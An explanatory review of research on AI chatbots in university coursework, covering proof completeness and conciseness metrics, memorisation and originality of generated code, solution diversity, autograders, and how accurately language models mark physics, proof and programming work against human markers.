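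A longer answer can also depart from what the question asked. In the Tartu programming tests, all five chatbots wrote full sets of methods for reading and changing variables, although the instructions were to create them only if necessary. Some added other methods that weren't requested. The chatbots lost no marks for these additions, but the additions couldn't make up for a missing requirement.

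Petrov and colleagues treat completeness and length as separate matters. A language model first checks that a solution's final answer is right. It then checks that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. Only solutions that pass both checks go on to a comparison of their quality, which has five parts:

| Quality | How Petrov and colleagues measure it |
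| --- | --- |
| Conciseness | Divide the number of words by the number in the shortest version with the same argument |
| Computational ease | A model compares two proofs and picks the one with less laborious calculation |
| Cognitive simplicity | A model picks the proof whose argument is easier to follow |
| Diversity | Sort the correct solutions among four attempts by technique and measure how varied they are |
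| Adaptivity | Ask for a particular technique and check that the solution is correct and uses it |

A 700-word proof that can be cut to 200 words without losing any of its argument has a conciseness ratio of 3.5, about the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lower ratio means less padding. But the ratio compares a proof only with a shorter version of itself, so a proof that skips its most important step could still have a ratio close to 1.

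The diversity measure is the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of a model's correct solutions that use a given technique. It is 0 if all four solutions use the same technique, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and about 1.39 if every solution uses a different one.

The completeness check greatly affects the ratings. When Petrov and colleagues removed the requirement for a correct and complete solution, the conciseness rating of GPT-5.6-Sol, the most accurate model, fell by 375 points. The rating of Step-3.5-Flash, which had solved only about a third of the problems, rose by 303. Many of its wrong solutions were brief, high-level arguments that looked elegant next to a full proof.

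The check is fairly reliable. Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and resolved the disagreements by hand. The check was right 93.5% of the time.

Asking for a shorter proof can cause omissions. A mild request for brevity lowered the typical model's success rate by 5.5 percentage points. A stronger request lowered it by 10.9 points, and the worst-affected model's rate by 31.7. Models skipped important steps or stated them without proof. This is better evidence of missing steps than the UCL induction question, because Petrov and colleagues gave the same models the same problems and changed only the instructions. A student who wants a short answer may do better to ask for a full one first and then a summary.

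A complete proof doesn't have to spell out everything. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may prefer a compressed argument, while a student may need the missing detail to learn from it, so they don't treat conciseness as good or bad in itself. Adaptivity is the only one of their five qualities for which one end of the scale is better for everyone.

A course also has its own rules about what students may take for granted. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two mark schemes for each problem. One allows any step that a specialist would find trivial. Under the other, students are expected to use the methods of the course and lose marks if they use an advanced theorem without deriving it. For example, the residue theorem can simplify some difficult integrals, but students who use it before the course has covered it may lose marks even if their answer is correct.

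The human experts marked with the specialist's scheme, so Gemini 3.0 Pro's pass rate of 86.4% measures how often its proofs satisfied a specialist. A lecturer who applied the course's rules might have accepted fewer proofs.

Whether a correct answer is complete can depend on the course. In the exercise about points with an odd number of lines, the *GTBench* reference solution cites the handshaking lemma, which states that the line ends add up to an even number, without proving it. This is enough in a course that has already proved the lemma, but when the lecturer sets the lemma as an exercise, the same citation would leave out the whole proof.

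## Are the answers original, or do they repeat known solutions?

Models from 2024 rarely reproduced long pieces of existing code in ordinary use, but newer models still tend to solve a problem in the same few ways. On 1,000 programming-contest problems, the model with the most varied solutions, out of 24 tested, showed about a third as much variety as people did. Models can also solve problems that nobody had solved before. In November 2026, one supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that solved a problem that had been open for decades.

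These results concern different meanings of originality, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim about an answer | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The model didn't copy it from a source | A search of the training text finds no match too long or distinctive to be a coincidence |
| It differs from other answers | A comparison with answers to the same question from people and from other runs and models |
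| The model worked it out | The problem has no published solution, or the published solution no longer fits |

None of this evidence shows whether the answer is the student's own work, which depends on how the student produced it.

### Copied text and copied code

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave ordinary writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then looked for passages of at least 50 characters in the models' output that also appeared exactly in a large collection of web pages. These passages made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model.

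Fifty characters is only about eight words, so many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% had one of 1,000. But chance doesn't explain all the overlap, because more than half of the texts that people wrote for similar tasks had no 50-character match. The models' news articles also overlapped with the web almost twice as much when the events fell within the period covered by the training data. Explanatory writing, which is the closest to coursework, had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

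Because an exact search misses paraphrases, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, looked for passages with a similar meaning. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training text is public. They measured how close each output was to the nearest passage in that text, then divided the result by the typical figure for new human writing. When SmolLM continued a document that someone had started, it scored about 1, so its text was about as new as a person's. It stayed closer to its training text when it had no document to continue. Students' questions also give a model something specific to respond to, but students use much larger models, which may behave differently.

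In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 6,917 Java methods from popular public projects. They gave it the first line and description of each method and asked for the code five times. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 and treated anything above 0.7 as suspicious.

| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Average of five answers above 0.7 | At least one answer above 0.7 |
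| --- | --- | --- |
| First line and description | 1.48% of methods | 3.35% of methods |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

The surrounding code may have helped the model recall the original. It also showed which names and helper methods were available, leaving fewer sensible ways to write the missing part. The higher rates probably don't apply to a student's own half-finished program, which isn't online, but they might apply to a template that a course has published and reused for years.

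One match is hard to explain as a coincidence. The task described to GPT-4 Turbo was to count the people who overtake someone in a queue. The model's code printed "Too chaotic" in some cases, as the original did, although that message wasn't in the description. The code appears to solve a published puzzle, so the model may have learned the message from any of several solutions. The match is good evidence that the puzzle was in the model's training data, but not that the model copied this particular file.

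### Why short solutions match without copying

*Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) rejects similarity as a test of memorisation because many small functions have only a few natural versions, so a model can produce a near-copy of code it has never seen. For example, most programmers who write a function to return the larger of two numbers will write nearly the same thing.

Students' programs match in the same way. In *An Approach to Detect Abnormal Submissions for CodeWorkout Dataset*, Hicks, Shi and colleagues examined work from before 2021, when students did not commonly use generative AI to cheat. Some exercises needed only about ten lines of code, and 93% of a student's solution could match another's with no other sign of cheating.

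Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tried to find out how much similarity indicates copying. They asked WizardCoder, a model with public training data, to complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that were not in it. Some of its answers for the unseen functions still matched the originals perfectly.

The researchers then set a stricter standard. The original function had to be more than ten lines long, with more than three possible paths through it. The two versions also needed a text similarity above 0.6 and at least one identical comment. Comments are good evidence because programmers can word them however they like. Only 24 of WizardCoder's answers met the standard, all for functions in its training data.

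By this standard, GPT-4o reproduced 1.12% of another 4,187 functions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 2.01%. These figures exclude any copied function whose comments the model changed. On the other hand, the researchers chose functions that appeared in many public projects, which made them unusually easy to memorise. It may be impossible to tell from the code whether the model copied a ten-line homework answer.

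### How software compares two programs

Teachers often check for copying with Moss or JPlag, which compare the structure of students' programs. Both still find a match when the only difference is the variable names, as Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, explains. Here is a program that adds up a list of marks:

```python
total = 0
for x in marks:
    total = total + x
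```

This one has the same structure but different names:

```python
s = 0
for x in data:
    s = s + x
```

JPlag converts each program into a sequence of labels for the kinds of instruction it contains. In simplified form, both programs become "assign, start loop, assign, end loop". According to *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024), JPlag then covers as much of one sequence as it can with pieces of the other and calculates the Dice coefficient. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number of labels in both programs. Here it is 2 × 4/(4 + 4) = 1, the highest possible score.

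The single line `s = sum(data)` does the same job, but its labels are "assign, call". Only "assign" matches, so the score falls to 2 × 1/(4 + 2) = 0.33. JPlag itself requires a minimum number of labels, so it couldn't compare programs this short.

Comparing characters gives a different result. Colombo and colleagues also calculated a similarity score by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, dividing by the length of the longer text, and subtracting the result from 1. Turning `total = total + x` into `s = s + x` takes ten edits, and the longer line has 17 characters, so the score is 1 − 10/17 ≈ 0.41. This measure is better than JPlag's at finding word-for-word copies but worse at finding the same structure under different names.

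### How similar are programs from one model?

*Too Hot To Handle* (Maisch, Sağlam and colleagues, 2026) used JPlag to compare nearly 10,000 Java programs that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote for four university assignments. About 65% of the programs compiled, and about 40% also passed more than half of the tests.

Those rates are far lower than the newer chatbots' results at Tartu, but they understate what a student would normally get. The researchers varied the temperature across its full range, and the code was badly garbled at the highest settings. They also never asked a model to repair a failed program.

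More than 99% of the generated programs resembled another generated program more closely than any two students' programs for the same assignment resembled each other. The paper's counts imply a slightly lower figure, about 98%, for the programs that passed enough tests. But other pairs from the same model had almost nothing in common. If many students handed in code from one model, some pairs, but not all, would probably match closely.

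Chatbots could also reduce copying between students. Tajdini and Verano Merino studied 1,614 submissions to an introductory Python course from 2022 and 2024. On one assignment, duplication between students was 60% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Students may have started asking chatbots instead of each other, but the two classes may also have differed in other ways.

### Do models use fewer methods than people?

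Two programs can have different structures but use the same algorithm. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) therefore tried to measure how many different algorithms models use. They asked 24 models for 50 C++ solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems, then compared the correct ones with people's solutions.

They used the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct solutions in a set. It is 1 if all the solutions are the same and equals the number of solutions if they have nothing in common. For two programs with similarity s, the weights w are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, and the score is exp(−Σ w log w). If s is 0.8, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the two programs count as 1.38 distinct solutions.

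| Source of the solutions | Average Vendi score |
| --- | --- |
| People | 14.27 |
| All 24 models together | 6.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied single model | 4.84 |

Combining the models helped only a little because they tended to produce the same methods, usually ones also more popular with people. Asking for a different solution each time worked better. With this prompt, the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 70.5% of the human score on problems with at least 25 correct solutions from both the model and people. A model's first few answers therefore don't show every method it can use.

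Even when Jangra and Muresan described an approach that a model didn't normally choose, only 34.7% of its answers used that approach, up from 15.4%.

The exact scores depend on an imperfect measure of similarity. Jangra and Muresan trained a small model to judge whether two programs used the same algorithm. When they gave it one similar pair and one different pair, as judged by six larger models, it ranked the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time. The study also compares one model with many people, each of whom may know only one method. The result matters most for a whole class, because students who all ask the same model will probably see fewer methods than students who work separately.

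In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI help produced a narrower range of solutions to algorithm problems than programmers without it. On system-design tasks, their solutions were as varied as those of the unaided group, with 13 distinct ideas compared with 11. With so few ideas, this difference is weak evidence that AI help increases variety, but the result suggests that AI doesn't always make people's work more alike.

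### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Reports and other written answers have more room to differ than short programs. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

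Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups on their chart, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Two Alibaba models also gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these results don't establish how alike the models are. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same question share a subject and many words even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that answers to unrelated questions are not a matched baseline.

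Schaeffer and colleagues still found considerable repetition. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, although there were also many less common comparisons. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. The effect therefore looks real but smaller than the first study suggested. Neither group collected people's answers to the same questions, so we don't know whether those would have been more varied.

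Both studies used general questions, many of them creative, so their figures don't apply directly to engineering reports. The closest coursework evidence is from AE 353, where many of ChatGPT's reports had the same structure regardless of the instructions.

### Changing a known problem

To test whether a model can do more than recall a solution, researchers can change a published problem and compare the scores on the two versions. The equilibrium exercise from the first section shows how this works:

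| Equation | Change | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x′ = x − x³ | None | 0 unstable, −1 and 1 stable |
| x′ = 4x − x³ | New number | 0 unstable, −2 and 2 stable |
| x′ = x³ − x | Signs reversed | 0 stable, −1 and 1 unstable |
| x′ = x − x³, with x never negative | New condition | 0 unstable, 1 stable |

A model that repeated the textbook answer would get all three altered versions wrong, but one that had learned the method could solve them all, even if it had memorised the original.

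Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 75 of the altered versions. The 15-point drop may mean that it recalled some of the original solutions, but the altered problems may also be harder. For example, a new number can turn a simple square root into an awkward one. If students scored equally well on both versions, recall would be the more likely cause of the model's drop.

Models have had mixed results on problems with changed conditions. In tests by Catir and colleagues, some programs ignored the television problem's unusual rule. But the newer models that Yang and Wang tested on impossible mechanics problems nearly always described the flaw, so they were not just repeating the solution to the original problem.

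### A relativity test that wasn't online

Researchers can also write new problems, as some have done in power engineering. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, used a new 21-question test of relativity in classical mechanics, or how motion looks to different observers. They asked each of three models every question 30 times in December 2025 and January 2026, when neither the questions nor the answers were online.

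| Who took the test | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning on | 84.9% to 85.9% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning off | 73.3% |
| 267 first-year physics students | 61.5% |

The models could not have got these scores by memorising the test, but the physics was standard textbook material. The scores therefore show that the models could apply familiar ideas to new questions. We can't tell from them how much higher the models would have scored on an equally difficult published test.

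On the first question, GPT-5.2 initially chose the wrong option in 97% of runs, while 87% of students got it right. Much of this gap came from the translation. The students' version used the Italian phrase "solidale al corpo", which means attached to a body and moving with it. The English version given to the models used "comoving", which has a specialised meaning in some work on Einstein's theory of relativity.

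When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2's score rose from about 3% to 80%. With extended reasoning, it scored between 93% and 97% on the reworded question. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either wording, so "comoving" was misleading but still understandable. The averages in the table use the clearer wording.

GPT-5.2 failed another question for reasons unrelated to translation. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes in a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. The question asks how the drone's speed relative to Alice compares with its speed relative to Roberto. The drone is always faster from Alice's point of view. If the boat moves at speed u and the drone at speed v, the drone moves at √(v² + u²) relative to Alice. For example, a drone flying at 4 metres per second has a speed of 5 metres per second relative to a boat moving at 3 metres per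 second.

GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that there wasn't enough information. As with the circuit diagrams, the model misread the picture but applied the right physics to its misreading. It described the drone as moving partly along the river, and for that path the answer would depend on the speeds. Extended reasoning raised the score only to between 7% and 13%, while 84% of students were right.

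The students' wrong answers were spread over several options, but a model that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option each time. Asking it the same question again would often not have exposed the error.

### Do models only match patterns?

The "comoving" error looks like pattern matching, because the model seems to have applied the word's specialised meaning to a question about ordinary motion. However, models can do more than return stored solutions with new names and numbers.

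The clearest counterexample is a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. If three towns can be joined by cables that cost 1, 2 and 3, the cheapest solution uses the first two, because they already connect all the towns. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard course method, takes the links in order of cost and skips any that would close a loop. Sorting the links makes its running time grow slightly faster than the number of links.

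*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), describes a faster algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and it makes no random choices. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. The three researchers wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their part was to check, simplify and clarify the work.

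The model could not have copied a solution that didn't exist. It may have combined techniques from its training text, but mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques. If combining known techniques counts as pattern matching, the term no longer distinguishes recalling a solution from finding one.

A single success doesn't show how often a model will solve an unfamiliar problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song also had the expertise to check the model's work, which a student with a new type of homework question may lack. A model that can find a new algorithm can still misread a drawing or ignore an unusual condition.

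Research and coursework also require different kinds of originality. A research result has to be new to everyone, but a student who works out Kruskal's algorithm on their own has done original coursework, even though the method is in textbooks. If the student handed in GPT-6.2 Astra's algorithm instead, the method would be new, but the student would not have found it.

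## How do graders find errors, and can a model do the marking?

Language models can give roughly the right mark to routine technical work, but they are still unreliable on answers that are partly wrong. In a January 2026 test at UCL, the best model's marks for typed physics answers differed from the human marker's by less than 8 percentage points on average. On university proofs, the strongest of seven models passed 38% of those that experts had failed. Newer models have since replaced both.

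Software, people and models look for errors in different ways, so they miss different ones.

### What an autograder checks

An autograder for code checks only how a program behaves on the inputs in its tests. The television programs that ignored a whole rule still passed 96.4% of Catir and colleagues' random tests. An autograder would need 82 such tests to have a 95% chance of catching such a program.

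In *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, Challen and Nordick (2025) describe a way to work out how many tests a question needs. Their software, Questioner, has supported a large introductory programming course since 2020. The teacher writes a description of the task and a correct solution. Questioner then generates random inputs, runs the teacher's and the student's programs on each one, and rejects the student's program if the two ever behave differently.

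To check whether the tests are good enough, Questioner makes small changes to the teacher's solution, creating broken programs called mutants. In one question, the program must check whether three numbers are in strictly increasing order. A mutant that lets the first two numbers be equal wrongly returns "true" for 2, 2, 5. Another compares only the last two numbers, so it wrongly returns "true" for 9, 2, 5. Questioner made nine mutants for this question and needed 21 random inputs to detect them all.

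Random inputs don't suit every question. Challen and Nordick give the example of a program that has to recognise two secret numbers, 88 and 888. A random whole number will almost never be either of them, so a program that always returns "false" would pass. Questioner detects the problem because some mutants survive, and the teacher can then add 88 and 888 to the inputs. But a student who misreads the question may make an error that no small change to the right solution would produce, and the mutants don't show whether the inputs would catch it.

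Questioner also treats the teacher's solution as correct by definition. Suppose that solution is meant to count the numbers in a list that are odd or positive, but it misses negative odd numbers because the teacher makes the Java mistake from the software testing textbook. The autograder would then reject every student solution that correctly counts −3.

Some structural requirements are easy to check automatically. Questioner can stop students from calling Java's built-in sorting method when the task is to write one, and it compares the length and complexity of their code with the teacher's. It can't judge whether a written explanation of the design makes sense, so a person or a model has to read it.

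### Following an error through a calculation

A human grader usually looks for the first wrong line in a derivation, then checks whether each later line would be correct if that line were correct. This shows whether the derivation contains one mistake or several.

Donaldson and colleagues tested models on handwritten physics solutions that contained deliberate errors. In one, the student used 0.16 m for the distance between two plates instead of the 0.15 m given in the question, then used the resulting field to find an acceleration. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer four marks out of five, while the human marker gave it one.

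An invented example shows how much of the calculation the error affects. Suppose the voltage between the plates is 300 V and the moving particle is an electron. The electric field is the voltage divided by the distance, and the acceleration is the field multiplied by the electron's charge and divided by its mass.

| Line | Right value | Student's value | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 0.15 m | 0.16 m | Wrong number copied |
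| Field | 2,000 V/m | 1,875 V/m | Right method, wrong value |
| Acceleration | 3.52 × 10¹⁴ m/s² | 3.30 × 10¹⁴ m/s² | Right method, wrong value |

Both results are about 6% too low, and the student has made only one mistake. Many courses have an "error carried forward" rule, under which the student loses a mark for the slip but keeps the marks for later steps that follow correctly from it. Gemini applied that rule, but the human marker decided that the wrong distance invalidated both the field and the acceleration.

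The model's mark of one out of five is defensible if the mark scheme gives marks for the numerical values. If it gives them for the method, the human's mark of four is better, because giving one means deducting marks several times for the same slip. Donaldson and colleagues treat the human mark as the standard, so they count this as a large error by the model, but they note that another person might have marked the answer differently.

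Markers have less room to disagree when a step is missing. In one relativity script, the student left out the conversion to the laboratory's frame of reference entirely. Every model gave the script seven marks out of 13 and divided them between the parts in the same way.

### How closely do people agree?

Donaldson and colleagues didn't measure how closely human markers agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how much disagreement with a model is too much. Three studies of proofs give some idea.

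In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts use a 0 to 7 scale to score 435 proofs that models had written for mathematics competition problems. More than one expert scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts had practised together beforehand and agreed on how to treat awkward cases, so markers on an ordinary course may differ more.

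*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined real coursework. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants separately marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. For each part, they chose a category from the mark scheme that described the quality of the solution. The two groups chose the same category 87% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 100% on one part to 70% on another. They often disagreed because one marker had missed an error.

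Percentages like these can overstate how consistent the markers are, since two people will sometimes agree by chance. Nader and colleagues therefore report kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of answers on which two markers agree and c is the share expected by chance. If two markers each accept 80% of proofs, they would be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 across pairs of the three teachers who marked the graduate graph theory proofs.

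### Measuring a model against a human marker

Here are a person's marks for five imaginary scripts, with the marks that two imaginary models gave them:

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | Script 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the two sets of marks, ignoring its direction. It is (40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 0)/5 = 20 points for Model A and 8 points for Model B.

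Correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line perfectly, 0 if there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 if they follow a falling line perfectly. Model A's marks have a correlation of 1 with the person's, although most of them are far too high. Model B's marks have a correlation of 0.95 with the person's.

The line itself shows what has gone wrong. It has the form

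model's mark = intercept + slope × person's mark

and a perfect marker would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A's line has an intercept of 50 and a slope of 0.5, so it would give half marks to a worthless answer. Model B's intercept is 6 and its slope is 0.9.

Model B is the better marker as it stands, but Model A's marks would be easier to correct. Subtracting 50 from each of Model A's marks and doubling the result would give exactly the person's marks. No such formula would correct Model B's marks, because it gives the same mark to scripts of different quality.

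### Marking physics answers at UCL

Donaldson and colleagues calculated these statistics for models that marked typed physics answers with the official mark scheme. GPT-4o wrote the answers, three for each of 18 questions.

| Model marker | Date of marking | Mean absolute error (points) | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Predicted mark when the human mark is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
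| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 19.12 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 78.76 | 83% |
| o1 | March 2025 | 19.13 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 88.28 | 90% |
| o3-mini-high | March 2025 | 11.30 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 31.38 | 45% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 9.15 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 30.70 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2026 | 7.61 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 9.60 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2026 | 9.50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 21% |

The last column comes from the fitted lines. For ChatGPT-5.1, the predicted mark for an answer that a person marked at 20% is 30.70 + 0.6892 × 20 ≈ 44%. If the pass mark were 40%, the model would typically pass an answer that a person had clearly failed. For an answer with full human marks, the lines for all three later models predict 98% or more, so the models differ mainly in how they mark weak answers.

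DeepSeek-V3.2 has the best line, but Gemini 3.0 Pro has the smallest average error. A line describes the typical mark, so a marker can have a good line while being too harsh on some answers and too generous on others. DeepSeek marked two of the questions about 31 points lower than the human marker did.

The predictions for a 20% answer are also less certain than they look. GPT-4o averaged between 58% and 87% in the three subjects, so the data behind the models probably included few answers that bad.

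The improvement between the two dates isn't all due to better models. In March 2025, each model received all three answers to a question in one request. How it marked the first answer may have influenced its marks for the others, and it may have overlooked details in the middle of a long request. The later models marked one answer at a time. Donaldson and colleagues didn't repeat the early test in this way, so the effect of better models can't be separated from the effect of the new procedure. However, o3-mini-high marked in batches and its line is almost the same as ChatGPT-5.1's, which suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal whatever the procedure.

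### Why convincing but false proofs pass

Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven language models as markers, comparing them with the experts who had scored the five models' university-level proofs. As before, a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Marker | Proofs it passed | Share of the experts' fails that it passed | Share of the experts' passes that it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
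| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | About 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | About 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others in the same row. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 722, and the experts would have failed 128 of those. If it passed a student's proof, there would be about a one in six chance that an expert would reject it. The figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is nearly the same.

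The faulty proof about networks whose points all have the same odd number of lines shows how a false argument can pass. Its intermediate result and conclusion are true, but it relies on the false claim that every network has an even number of lines. A marker who checks only for the expected statements will find them all, so noticing the error requires checking whether each reason is true, perhaps by trying a network with a single line.

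Ma and colleagues found this kind of failure when they inspected 50 proofs on which their model marker disagreed with the experts. The marker gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the mark scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. It marked too harshly about as often, for example by deducting marks twice for one flaw or requiring a reason for every tiny step.

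A proof's appearance may also affect its score. Two of the markers that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were only about 0.16, so typesetting explains very little of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

Leniency also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts' on the scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, which extends calculus to complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted standard steps in these proofs without explanation, while the models required every step to be written out.

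A marker that can't solve a problem will find it hard to recognise a wrong solution. In the UCL test with handwritten scripts, models that were better at solving text-based physics problems tended to make smaller marking errors. The correlation was −0.68, but it comes from only a handful of models.

Even an imperfect marker can help someone choose between several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and their marker picked the one it scored highest. Human experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points out of 7. Always choosing the best of the 16 would have given 4.62. When the marker could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect", the average fell to 2.48, because those labels didn't separate fairly good proofs from hopeless ones.

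### Mark schemes and partial credit

Partial credit is hard because the marker has to decide how much of an unfinished or faulty argument would remain in a correct one. In the UCL test with handwritten scripts, the models that could read images directly made almost no errors when marking perfect solutions but much larger errors on flawed ones, so handwriting was not the main difficulty.

A mark scheme usually helps. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 only the problem and the proof, its mark was within one point of the experts' 49.5% of the time. With a reference solution and a mark scheme, this rose to 76.5%. Taking the middle mark from five runs raised it only slightly, to 77.7%, still about ten percentage points below the agreement between experts. Without the reference solution and scheme, o3 overmarked bad proofs especially, giving those in the lowest range 1.7 points too many on average.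 Agreement also fell when the researchers replaced the scheme the experts had used with a different one.

*Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a quiz in industrial electronics. Students had to explain voltage dividers, sketch two batteries connected in parallel to a load, and derive expressions for the circuit. The system generated three separate model markings of each script, which a model then combined. With a text version of the lecturer's own solution, GPT-5.2 differed from the lecturer's marks by 7.8 points out of 100 on average and was neither too harsh nor too generous overall. Without the solution, the average difference rose to 10.2 points, and the marks were 6.4 points too high on average. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with the solution and also became too generous without it.

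These results come from three questions, one lecturer and a course with about 15 students. The system could refer a script to a person when its three markings differed by at least 40 points, which happened for about 17% of the scripts. This limit is very loose, since markings of 45 and 80 for the same script would go through without a check. The researchers had to add another safeguard after models occasionally invented an answer where the student had left a blank.

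The evidence from UCL is less clear. Donaldson and colleagues say that marking became much less reliable without a mark scheme, and they dropped that condition from later tests. But three of five early models with figures for both conditions had a smaller average error without the scheme. Those models may have been too weak to use a detailed scheme properly.

Telling a model how strict to be can also change the marks a lot. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mark 28 discrete mathematics exams. They used a strict prompt, which required explicit evidence and complete justification, and a more liberal one, which allowed credit for valid ideas even if the notation or presentation was poor. The liberal prompt brought every model closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the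 total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00.

Gemini's correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The liberal prompt brought the marks to about the right level but made Gemini worse at ranking the students. The researchers wrote this prompt after noticing that the strict one produced marks that were too low on the same exam, so it may not work as well on another.

An average error of 8 points is also large given that the published statistics imply the human totals covered a range of only about 30 points. If those totals followed a bell curve, giving every student the class average would have produced an error of about 6 points. On average, none of the models matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of the individual questions.

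Instructions may have little effect on how a model marks proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro mark with the specialist's scheme and then with the stricter course scheme. Its correlation with the experts' scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the specialist's scheme, so a model that followed the course scheme closely should have agreed with them much less. A lecturer who bans a theorem would therefore need to check separately for its use.

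### Marking code by reading it

The two course studies here found that models' marks for code agreed poorly with teachers' marks, even though code might seem easier for a model to mark because a program either works or doesn't.

Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models mark 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course. Each answer could receive 0, 0.5 or 1. The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers, and GPT-5 to 30%. Every model gave a lower average mark than the teachers did.

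Jukiewicz measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the marks are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one marker is consistently stricter than the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed best with the teachers, at 0.47, and GPT-5 reached 0.38. Haiku was an older, smaller model. It was the most generous of the 18 models, which probably helped it match generous teachers.

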